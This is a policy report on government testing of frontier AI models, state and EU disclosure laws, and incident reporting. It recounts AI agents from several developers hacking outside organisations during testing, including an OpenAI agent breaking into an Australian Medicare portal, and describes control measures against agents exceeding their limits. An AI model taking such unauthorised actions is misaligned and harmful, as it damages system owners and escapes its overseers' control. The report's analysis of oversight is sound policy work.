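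Trump signed the order privately on 2 June, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a client note from the lobbying firm BGR. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) notes that the text is nearly identical to the draft Politico published on 22 May. The most important change cut the period of government access before release from up to 90 days to up to 30. Industry representatives had argued that the longer period would slow their products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

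The draft already contained the clause disclaiming licensing, so the new text did not address Sacks's reported objection any better than the old one. It only shortened the delay, which also reduces the testers' workload. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent period in which developers released six models in three months. If all six had gone through a 90-day review, the government would have been reviewing about six models at any one time, compared with about two under a 30-day review.

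### Section 3 of the order, step by step

The arrangement for developers is in section 3 of the order, and the text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) is short enough to follow closely. A developer that takes part would go through four steps:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model it is working on is a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials measure the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark, and the director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others in the defence department.
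3. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access to it for up to 30 days, under agreed protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order has no fifth step in which anyone approves the release.

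The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build all this, in consultation with the White House and the Commerce Department. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the signed text, unlike the first draft, specifies that Commerce acts through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent. But the order doesn't require the NSA's director to consult NIST about the determination, and it never mentions CAISI. Ropes & Gray (2026) point out that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, makes the final decision. The choice makes technical sense because the NSA employs some of the government's best hackers, but the agency rarely explains itself in public.

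The wording is slightly ambiguous about what the director determines. "Such a determination" follows a phrase about setting the threshold, so it may refer to the threshold, the ruling on each model, or both.

The 30 days in the order run up to the day when the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", although many summaries describe them as a period before public release. Under these terms, the government would have had access to Mythos Preview before the Glasswing partners did. The public release could follow months later, and the order doesn't specify how long the partners' head start should last.

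Section 3 also does not specify how to choose the trusted partners. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who favoured the order overall, count this among its real drawbacks, because officials who help to choose can favour some companies over others, and anyone they leave out may be less prepared for an attack. Section 2 directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". The Treasury meeting in April left these organisations out. However, section 3 does not guarantee them a place among the trusted partners.

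Clause 3(c) bars reading section 3 as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that the president could not have created such a requirement without a statute anyway, and that courts would have stopped him. If so, the administration gave up no power by including the clause. The clause also governs only how section 3 is read. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them, export control, against Anthropic ten days later.

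Section 5 also provides that the order creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government. A developer whose model leaked from a government computer could not sue for breach of the order and would have to rely on another law or a separate contract. A bank that officials left off the list of partners could not sue under the order either.

### A framework that few people have seen

The 60 days ran out on Saturday 1 August. On Monday 3 August, a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials went through it with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other developers on Tuesday 4 August, and that the White House had no plans to publish it. The companies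 at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026).

Reporters disagree about how much those companies already knew. On the day, Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had yet to see the details. A month later, on 9 September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House had shared a draft, that industry had sent back changes, and that nobody at the August meeting could scan or photograph the final document. Both accounts could be true if the companies had seen only an early version. Those who attended have since had to rely on memory, and so have the sources for everything the press knows about the contents.

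The fullest account is Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August. The table sets it and related reports beside the order.

| | Text of the order | Framework, according to press accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those whose cyber capability passes a classified threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks; no clear definition of either |
| Open-weight models | No mention | Excluded |
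| Who reviews | The NSA's director determines coverage | Various officials, with no single office in charge |
| When | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | A 30-day review, preferably of a model close to its public release |
| Security | Protections to be agreed | High-security storage, limits on which employees can use the model, detailed access logs |
| Trusted partners | Chosen jointly, without stated criteria | Not named; unclear whether foreign governments can qualify |

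The order and the framework define a covered model differently. The order relies on a measurement of hacking ability. The framework, as sources describe it, also considers other national security risks and leaves the threshold vague. One source told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies "you know when you're making" a new frontier model. This may work for the few companies that talk to officials every week, but a smaller developer without that contact cannot tell whether its next model counts. Sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to be left out.

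The preference for testing nearly finished models is reasonable, because a government that had tested only the weaker early version of Mythos Preview would have underestimated the danger. But late testing leaves the developer less time to fix what testers find, unless it is willing to delay the launch.

The exclusion of open-weight models is harder to defend on security grounds. Nobody can recall an open model, so testing it before release ought to matter more. According to Axios, the framework expressly leaves open models unrestricted once they are released. In the administration's defense, open models are usually less capable than the most advanced models, and many of the best come from Chinese companies that would not volunteer for testing. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the consultant Joseph Hoefer said of two such models in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework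 means for China*. CAISI can also test an open model after its release without anyone's permission, as it did with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025.

Those arguments do not cover an American company that is about to publish the weights of a strong model. Officials seem aware of this gap. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, they told companies at the August meeting that extending the framework to open-weight models was under consideration.

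No public account identifies a model that has gone through the finished framework. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the company released in stages at the government's request, came out before August. GPT-6 Astra followed in September and is the obvious candidate, since OpenAI rated it "Critical" for cyber risk. But neither the company nor the government has said publicly that the NSA determined that the model was covered or that the 30-day review took place. Semafor's sources expected the framework to mirror evaluations that were already under way. If it did, a developer may have noticed little change in August, and an outsider could hardly tell a framework review from an ordinary CAISI test.

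### The autumn: an accord, a task force and a list of practices

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the document was still unreleased on 10 September, and Conner found the same in October. Meanwhile, the White House turned to a different kind of agreement.

On 29 September, Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The companies promised to monitor their models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to prevent them from hacking into other systems. According to Crowell & Moring, a team inside each company is to check that these controls work, with additional outside audits and board oversight. Trump accurately called this "self-policing", since each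 company examines itself and hires someone to check, whereas under the June order government staff would examine the model. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor whether the companies keep their promises.

Outside auditors could in principle do much of what CAISI does, and with more staff. But the AP notes that a developer can limit what auditors see and can drop them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked the agency what role is left for government testers if companies are to set up and hire their own evaluators. Two possible answers are that the government knows things private auditors do not, such as which weapons or networks a foreign adversary is working on, and that it does not depend on developers for payment.

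On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is also involved. Its first task is a report on risks and opportunities, due within 120 days, or by early February 2027 if counted from the announcement. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the AP that these appointments frame model safety as a security matter for the executive to settle in secret. The June order had already suggested this approach by giving the NSA a role.

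On 16 October CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, joined the NSA and CISA in publishing ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. It had become clear over the summer that testing can itself be dangerous. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) recounts how systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked outside organisations during testing. The practices apply above all to unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, the kind of model that developers may lend to the government.

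The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instruction from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that break the limits set on it. In an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target, but here the AI system is the source, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. The practices include:

- giving an agent only the access its task needs, with network traffic limited to an approved list and routed through a monitored gateway;
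- assuming that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup;
- having a way to shut agents down quickly, and confirming that the monitoring works before starting them again;
- telling CAISSI and the NSA about incidents and near-misses.

The last item partly fills a gap in the August framework, which has no process for companies to report incidents publicly, according to Axios. The agencies also ask developers to share details with the public "where appropriate" (The Vanguard USA, *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*), but companies have not promised to do so.

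### Whether a voluntary test can be trusted

A developer that wants the test to succeed can remove the filters, supply the tools that get the most out of the model, and lend testers its engineers. A company under compulsion might do only what the law requires and offer none of this. Cooperation worked well in the repair of ChatGPT Agent, where both sides wanted the flaw fixed.

The interests of developers and testers diverge when a finding would delay a launch or frighten customers. The developer decides which version the testers get, and when. No one has reported that the framework requires developers to return for testing after a significant update. Tech Policy Press argues that any trigger for review, published or classified, must be paired with a way to detect such updates, because further training can alter what a model does. Testers also need the developer's consent for the next test,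 which gives them a reason to be tactful, though AISI's December report on OpenAI's models was blunt. Publishing the reports helps discourage leniency, since other researchers can criticise a report that is too kind.

Testing also has problems of method that no agreement would solve. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the AP that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. If evaluators check only whether an agent booked the right flight, they can miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Similarly, if a hacking test measures only whether an agent reached its target, the agent would get the same score even if it also attacked a computer it was not supposed to touch.

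Developers can also train models, on purpose or not, on the questions in a widely available test, so government testers want questions that no model has been trained on. DualChem, the first benchmark from a partnership between CAISSI and the data company Scale AI, has 600 such questions on chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. On average, the models answered about half the questions correctly, and they usually gave an answer even when they identified a question as dual-use. The partners announced their collaboration in February 2025, so this first result took well over a year. Scale also isn't fully independent of the industry, because Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of it in 2025.

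### Whether the agencies can keep up

The main constraint on testing is the cost of the people who design a realistic network, watch for mistakes in the setup and read through what the agent did. Computing time costs less. At the price of AISI's December runs, a dozen attempts on its hardest network cost about $2,000. CAISI's budget of $10 million a year leaves very little for each test when it has to cover hacking, biology and chemistry for five developers' models.

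The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April its new director lost the job within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months, according to the AP. The head of its parent institute now runs it as well. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. OpenAI may find the tests useful, or it may prefer an examiner it knows to a stricter one.

The NSA has far more money and many more hackers than CAISI, so CAISI's weakness need not stop the June order's review of cyber capability from working. That weakness matters more for everything outside the review, including biological risks and the behaviour of agents, and for what the public learns. Taylor, who founded the centre, argues that the capacity to check AI systems is falling behind the systems themselves. He wants public, standardised tests with formal reasoning built in. He now runs an AI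 company that might profit from such tests, but the record of the past year supports his claim that checking is falling behind.

### What outsiders can check

In June the White House issued a directive on the centre's public reports, Gizmodo reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had suddenly stopped. The centre has since published guidance and contributed to DualChem, but its public assessments of how safely particular systems perform have not resumed. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had also recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and money. Outsiders cannot tell which is happening without the public reports.

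As a result, the best public evidence about the hacking ability of American models comes from a British agency. AISI's December report gives the number and cost of the runs and lists the conditions that made the task easier, so readers can use its own figures to dispute its conclusions. For the American review, the public has only the text of the order and some journalists' accounts of a document their sources could not copy. It does not know the threshold, which models were reviewed, what the results were or who the trusted partners are. Several senators have written to ask for details, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical account from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

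Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published its benchmark, developers could train on it, and attackers would learn which abilities the government finds hardest to defend against. The order therefore classifies the benchmarking process. But it does not require secrecy for the rest of the framework, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) points out. Officials could publish how a company applies, who conducts the review, how long it takes and what makes an organisation a trusted partner without revealing the test questions. Scale similarly described the DualChem test and its results but withheld the questions.

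Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that without an order the government would keep getting access informally, on terms set case by case. The order set a basic legal framework and a time limit for those dealings. A hospital or regional bank that wants to be a trusted partner still has no published address to apply to.

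## Disclosure requirements on developers

A disclosure requirement obliges a developer to give specified information to an authority or the public by a deadline, and an authority can seek a penalty if the developer doesn't. Under the June order, by contrast, a developer can decline to tell the American government anything about a new model. California has had a disclosure law for frontier models since 1 January 2026, three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025.

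### The parts of a duty to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, includes a duty to report accidents. Like any duty of this kind, it has six parts:

- Who reports: a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.
- What triggers the duty: the developer discovers a "critical safety incident".
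- What the report contains: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it arose from the developer's internal use of the model.
- Who receives it: the state's Office of Emergency Services.
- How soon: within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours to the police or another suitable authority if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- The penalty: up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek in court.

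A gap in one part of a disclosure law can make the other parts ineffective. California's SB 53, for example, requires all frontier developers to report incidents, but its fines apply only to "large" ones, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The figure of 10^26 counts every addition and multiplication in training, including later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second without a pause, would need almost four months to reach it. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computing it will use, so it can tell whether the law will apply. The classified benchmark in the June order measures hacking ability directly, but only once there is a model to test. However, a smaller model trained to be very good at hacking would not be covered by a law that counts operations.

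Reports can also cover different subjects. A capability report describes what a model can do, such as how often it writes a working exploit. A safeguard report describes the developer's precautions, including filters, limits on access and protection of the weights against theft. An incident report describes something that has gone wrong. A bank supervisor would want the capability report before the model's release, and the owner of a hacked server needs the incident report quickly.

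### What California asks for

SB 53's most detailed requirements cover safeguards. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it decides that a model has dangerous abilities, what it does in that case, how it secures unreleased weights and how it responds to incidents. The company chooses its own thresholds, but it violates the law if it doesn't follow its framework. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

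A developer must publish a "transparency report", which includes information about a model's capabilities, before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer need only give its website, a way to get in touch, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. It also sends the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. This summary is the only routine report that could reach the state before a model's release.

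The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. California's attorney general could sue a developer that invented such a risk to attract customers, as some people suspected Anthropic of doing in April.

Much depends on what counts as a catastrophic risk. A model must be able to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must do so in one of three ways:

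- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

This definition fits hacking poorly. It covers an agent that attacks a power grid on its own, but probably not a criminal who directs a model step by step and has it write the exploits, because a human is supervising and the clause on expert help covers only weapons of mass destruction. Yet officials worried about Mythos in large part because it could give human attackers skilled help. The gap may shrink as models need less direction. The agents in AISI's December test worked for hours at a time, and a court might not regard one instruction at the start as meaningful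 oversight. A developer can also address the risk of its models helping human hackers in its own framework, which SB 53 then requires it to follow.

### New York's clock and Illinois's auditors

The original bill for New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act set fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final version lowered them to $1 million and $3 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment also replaced the computing-power test for "large" developers with a revenue test like California's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the statute page for the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

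The New York State Legislature's amended text of the RAISE Act copies California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word, so it has the same problem with hacking. But it sets a stricter deadline of 72 hours, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White) lists among the marked departures from California's law. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. The second condition matters because a company could otherwise delay the deadline by putting off its formal determination. The word "or" leaves some doubt about which moment counts when the two differ, and a regulator would presumably argue for the earlier one.

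New York also requires more detail in a framework than California does. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires a description of how it "approaches" each one. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, will receive the reports and can write rules that add to the reporting requirements.

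A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a disclosure statement on file. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contact people, not what its models can do. Unlike a licensing body, the office has no legal power to turn down a developer because its model is dangerous. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

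Illinois went further by requiring outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), or on 7 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The version of the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids the auditor and developer to have a financial interest in each other and bars any payment that depends on the audit's result. The developer must let the auditor see unredacted documents, but may forbid copying and require that they be read on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

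The Illinois law partly answers the complaint that the White House accord lets companies choose how much their auditors see. But the Illinois auditor checks whether a company has followed the law and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass its audit every year with a very dangerous model.

Auditors may also be scarce. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates at first, because financial auditors tend to lack expertise in AI safety and AI researchers tend to lack auditing experience. A draft of California's SB 53 delayed audits until 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the enacted law does not require audits.

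### The European Union's wider duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its main threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. The provider must also test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

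Providers of all general-purpose models, with some exceptions for open-source ones, must keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. They must also describe the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out that the exceptions do not apply to open models with systemic risk. The EU's rules therefore cover the strong open models that the White House's August framework reportedly leaves out.

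The EU AI Act's duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks that include cyber offence and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but the duties behind it apply to all providers, and those that don't sign have to show that they comply in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral have signed.

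The code's description of cyber offence is much closer to the concern about Mythos than California's definition is. It includes models that make sophisticated attacks easier to carry out, for instance by automatically finding flaws and generating exploits. A signatory must assess that risk and send the AI Office a report on the model by the time it puts the model on the EU market, or in some cases shortly afterwards.

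Under the code, a provider must first report an incident within a set time of learning that its model was involved. The limit is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. The provider must then update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.

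OpenAI notified the EU under the act that its agents had broken into the AI model host Hugging Face in July, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

The table compares the four laws. Illinois's deadline for incidents and its fines come from Latham & Watkins' account of the signed act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
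|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Model threshold | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^25 for systemic risk |
| Heavier duties for | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | All models with systemic risk |
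| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Annual compliance audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

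California's maximum fine is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million and a smaller share for a larger company. The European maximum stays at 3% of turnover as a company grows, so one with €20 billion in turnover could owe €600 million. American developers may care more about the publicity of a lawsuit than about the fine. Even so, a company that expects a report to delay a valuable launch would find it cheaper to withhold the report and pay the $1 million.

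### The Commission's letters of August 2026

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and further information from the provider of a general-purpose model. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, the deadline, and the fines for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. Unless the office sent the letters in batches, the earlier date is more likely, because the 29th was a Saturday.

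One set of letters concerned safety and security: how developers protect their models, whether outsiders evaluate them, and how developers monitor them once they are in use. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has reportedly confirmed that they include developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In October, Arab 48 reported that the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies about safety measures. If Mondaq's account is right, that figure probably refers to the letters on training data.

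The August letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. Article 91 suggests that a model provider could not have ignored them, because it obliges the provider to supply what the Commission asks for. The title leaves some doubt, since Mondaq says a company may ignore a "simple" request about certain AI systems built on top of models, although it risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. If a model provider's answer is inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model itself and, in serious cases, restrict its sale.

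A government request for information can cover subjects that no reporting form covers. But it can come too late, because officials have to know enough to ask, and they may not ask about a model that the company has never mentioned.

### What the laws would have required about Mythos Preview

In April, SB 53 was the only one of the American laws in force. Anthropic's revenue was far above the law's $500 million threshold, and training a model as strong as Mythos had very probably taken more than the 10^26 operations that the law also sets as a threshold. Before the launch, the company's main duty to the state was to submit a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. California may therefore have known about Mythos early, but outsiders cannot check because the summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

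SB 53 required Anthropic to have a transparency report ready on 7 April, even though it was not selling Mythos Preview to the public. The law defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Glasswing partners used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software, which is use by any ordinary reading. Lending the model to CAISI for testing would not have counted as deployment, because the main purpose would have been evaluation.

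Anthropic could meet this duty with a system card, the technical document that developers usually publish with a new model. The report had to summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, but it did not have to include the number of exploits the model had written. None of the four laws sets up a system for reporting the flaws that a model finds in other companies' software.

After the launch, a substantially modified version would have needed a new report. The stronger version that AISI tested in May may have counted as substantially modified. The developer's own framework explains how it decides when a change is substantial, so the initial decision was Anthropic's.

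If New York's law had already applied, it would also have required the disclosure statement and set shorter deadlines for reporting incidents. Under Illinois's law as it will stand in 2028, an auditor could have checked whether Anthropic followed its own framework when it decided to withhold the model, though perhaps not until a year later.

The EU could have learned of Mythos Preview before other governments did. If Anthropic intended to offer the model in Europe, it had to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training would pass 10^25 operations, which could be months before a launch. The code would then have called for a report on the model's cyber risk. But a small programme for selected partners may not count as placing a model on the EU market, and in April the Commission could not yet impose fines. Since August, the Commission has been able to ask Anthropic for the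 documents.

### The federal duty that lapsed

The United States briefly had a federal reporting requirement that suited Mythos better than any of these laws. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training, or planning to train, models using more than 10^26 operations. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence.

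Those companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of safety tests. The order named tests of a model's ability to find software vulnerabilities and develop exploits. Companies had to report "on an ongoing basis", so Commerce could have learned of such an ability before a model's launch.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring developers to report every quarter, but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the executive order that imposed the reporting duty on 20 January 2025. If the duty had survived, Anthropic would have had to give Commerce its test results on Mythos. Instead, it briefed officials voluntarily. Even with the duty in place, Commerce would have needed people able to judge the results, and the order did not let it stop a release.

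No such federal duty appears to exist now, since the June order, the September accord and the October practices are all voluntary. A 2022 law directs CISA to require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. That duty falls on the organisation under attack, so it doesn't require a developer to report what its model did to someone else.

All three states let a developer meet the state's duty on incidents by following an equivalent federal rule or guidance document that the state has designated. Once a developer declares that it will follow the federal document, failing to do so breaks state law, so a voluntary federal guideline could become binding on a company that opted for it. Illinois accepts only a federal document that also requires independent audits, and none of the current arrangements is known to require them.

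The White House might prefer no state AI laws. IAPP notes that New York passed the RAISE Act despite an executive order that sought to limit such laws through federal lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but Congress could override state AI laws.

### The Medicare portal, date by date

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent with the task of researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in the Australian parliament in November, show what happened next. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out by date:

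- 19 June, between about four and five in the morning (still 18 June in the United States): The agent fails to get non-public data from one government institute and turns to the Medicare portal, which Services Australia runs. It makes the server carry out instructions without a password, reads parts of internal program files, obtains a list of files and creates a small test file.
- 12 August: By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
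- 10 September: OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public.
- 11 September: Staff find the email during a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: Services Australia confirms that the vulnerability exists. It reports the incident to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency, the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

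The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in New York on 23 September and complained, "It took until September 10 before there was any notification at all". OpenAI said that it had found no evidence of access to patient records and that its models "took actions we did not intend".

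OpenAI documented the breach after 54 days and told the victim 29 days later. It does not appear to have broken any law by waiting. SB 53 was in force, but it covers only four kinds of incident. Three require death, injury or a realised catastrophe, none of which occurred. The fourth requires a model to deceive its own developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Albanese said the agent "found a way around those blocks", but he was describing the portal's protections, and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI.

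The table shows when each deadline would have passed if the incident had qualified, assuming it was discovered on 12 August, the latest possible date.

| Rule | Would the incident qualify? | Latest deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Probably not | 27 August |
| New York RAISE, had it been in force | Probably not; same definition | 15 August |
| Illinois SB 315, had it been in force | Probably not; same definition | 15 August |
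| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | Doubtful; the agent was internal and the harm was small and outside the EU | 17 August |

OpenAI's email would have missed all of these deadlines. However, none of these rules would have required the company to write to Services Australia, because the reports go to an American state or to the AI Office. California's officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the list does not include foreign governments. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities", which is broad enough to include the Australian government.

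Australian law did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion. The rules on data breaches place the duty to notify on the organisation that holds personal information, and OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had reached any. The rules for critical infrastructure likewise bind the operator. These rules are designed for attacks that the victim knows about and the attacker does not want to report. In this case OpenAI knew about the intrusion, but Services Australia's own systems had not detected it. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and it plans AI safety legislation in 2027. A duty on developers to notify the owner of any system their model enters without permission would have covered this case.

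The example also shows two limits of deadlines. First, they start only when the developer discovers or comes to believe that an incident has occurred, so they never start for a company that doesn't read its logs. OpenAI found the breach because it chose to look back through old runs, and a law that punished prompt reporters while ignoring careless ones would discourage such reviews. Second, deadlines don't ensure that the right officials see a report quickly. A three-day deadline does little good if the report sits in a public inbox and takes nine days to reach the head of government. New York's requirement that developers name three contacts helps officials reach a company, but companies also need a number to call in government.

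### Attackers, trade secrets and paperwork

A published account of what a model can attack, and how, might help criminals. SB 53 addresses this mainly by sending different information to the public and the state. The public gets summaries, and developers may redact what they must to protect public safety, national security or their own cybersecurity. Incident reports and assessments of internal use go to the state in confidence. This seems enough for capability reports, since a score on a hacking test doesn't help anyone break into a particular bank. Incident reports are riskier because an early one might describe a vulnerability that nobody has fixed, as the Medicare email did. California limits access to reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know, but a central store of such reports would still be an attractive target.

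Developers may also redact trade secrets. They must describe what kind of material they have removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. The arrangement is reasonable, but nobody in California routinely compares the redacted and full versions, as the Illinois auditor will be able to do. Until then, the best check may be the company's own staff. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation or a serious danger to the attorney general or a federal authority. Engineers in other jobs have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

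The complaint about paperwork is the most convincing of the three. California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, although not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Requiring them to publish may change little at the careful companies. It may even make frameworks vaguer, because a company can now be fined for breaking a precise promise. But the law also prevents a developer from quietly dropping its framework when a competitor gets ahead. The developer has to publish the change and a justification, which journalists and rivals will read.

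From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report that counts incidents without naming companies. Agents from several leading developers hacked outside organisations in 2026, but the count could still be zero under the law's current definition of an incident. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027, but only to those of frontier models and developers, not to the definition of an incident. New York's office can require further reports by writing a rule.

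## Disclosure of the software flaws that models find

When an AI model finds a flaw in someone else's software, such as a web server or a video library, often only the software's maker can repair it. Publishing the flaw early lets users protect themselves, but it also helps attackers exploit it. The AI laws don't cover reports of these flaws, so developers follow customs that security researchers worked out over decades for flaws that humans found one at a time.

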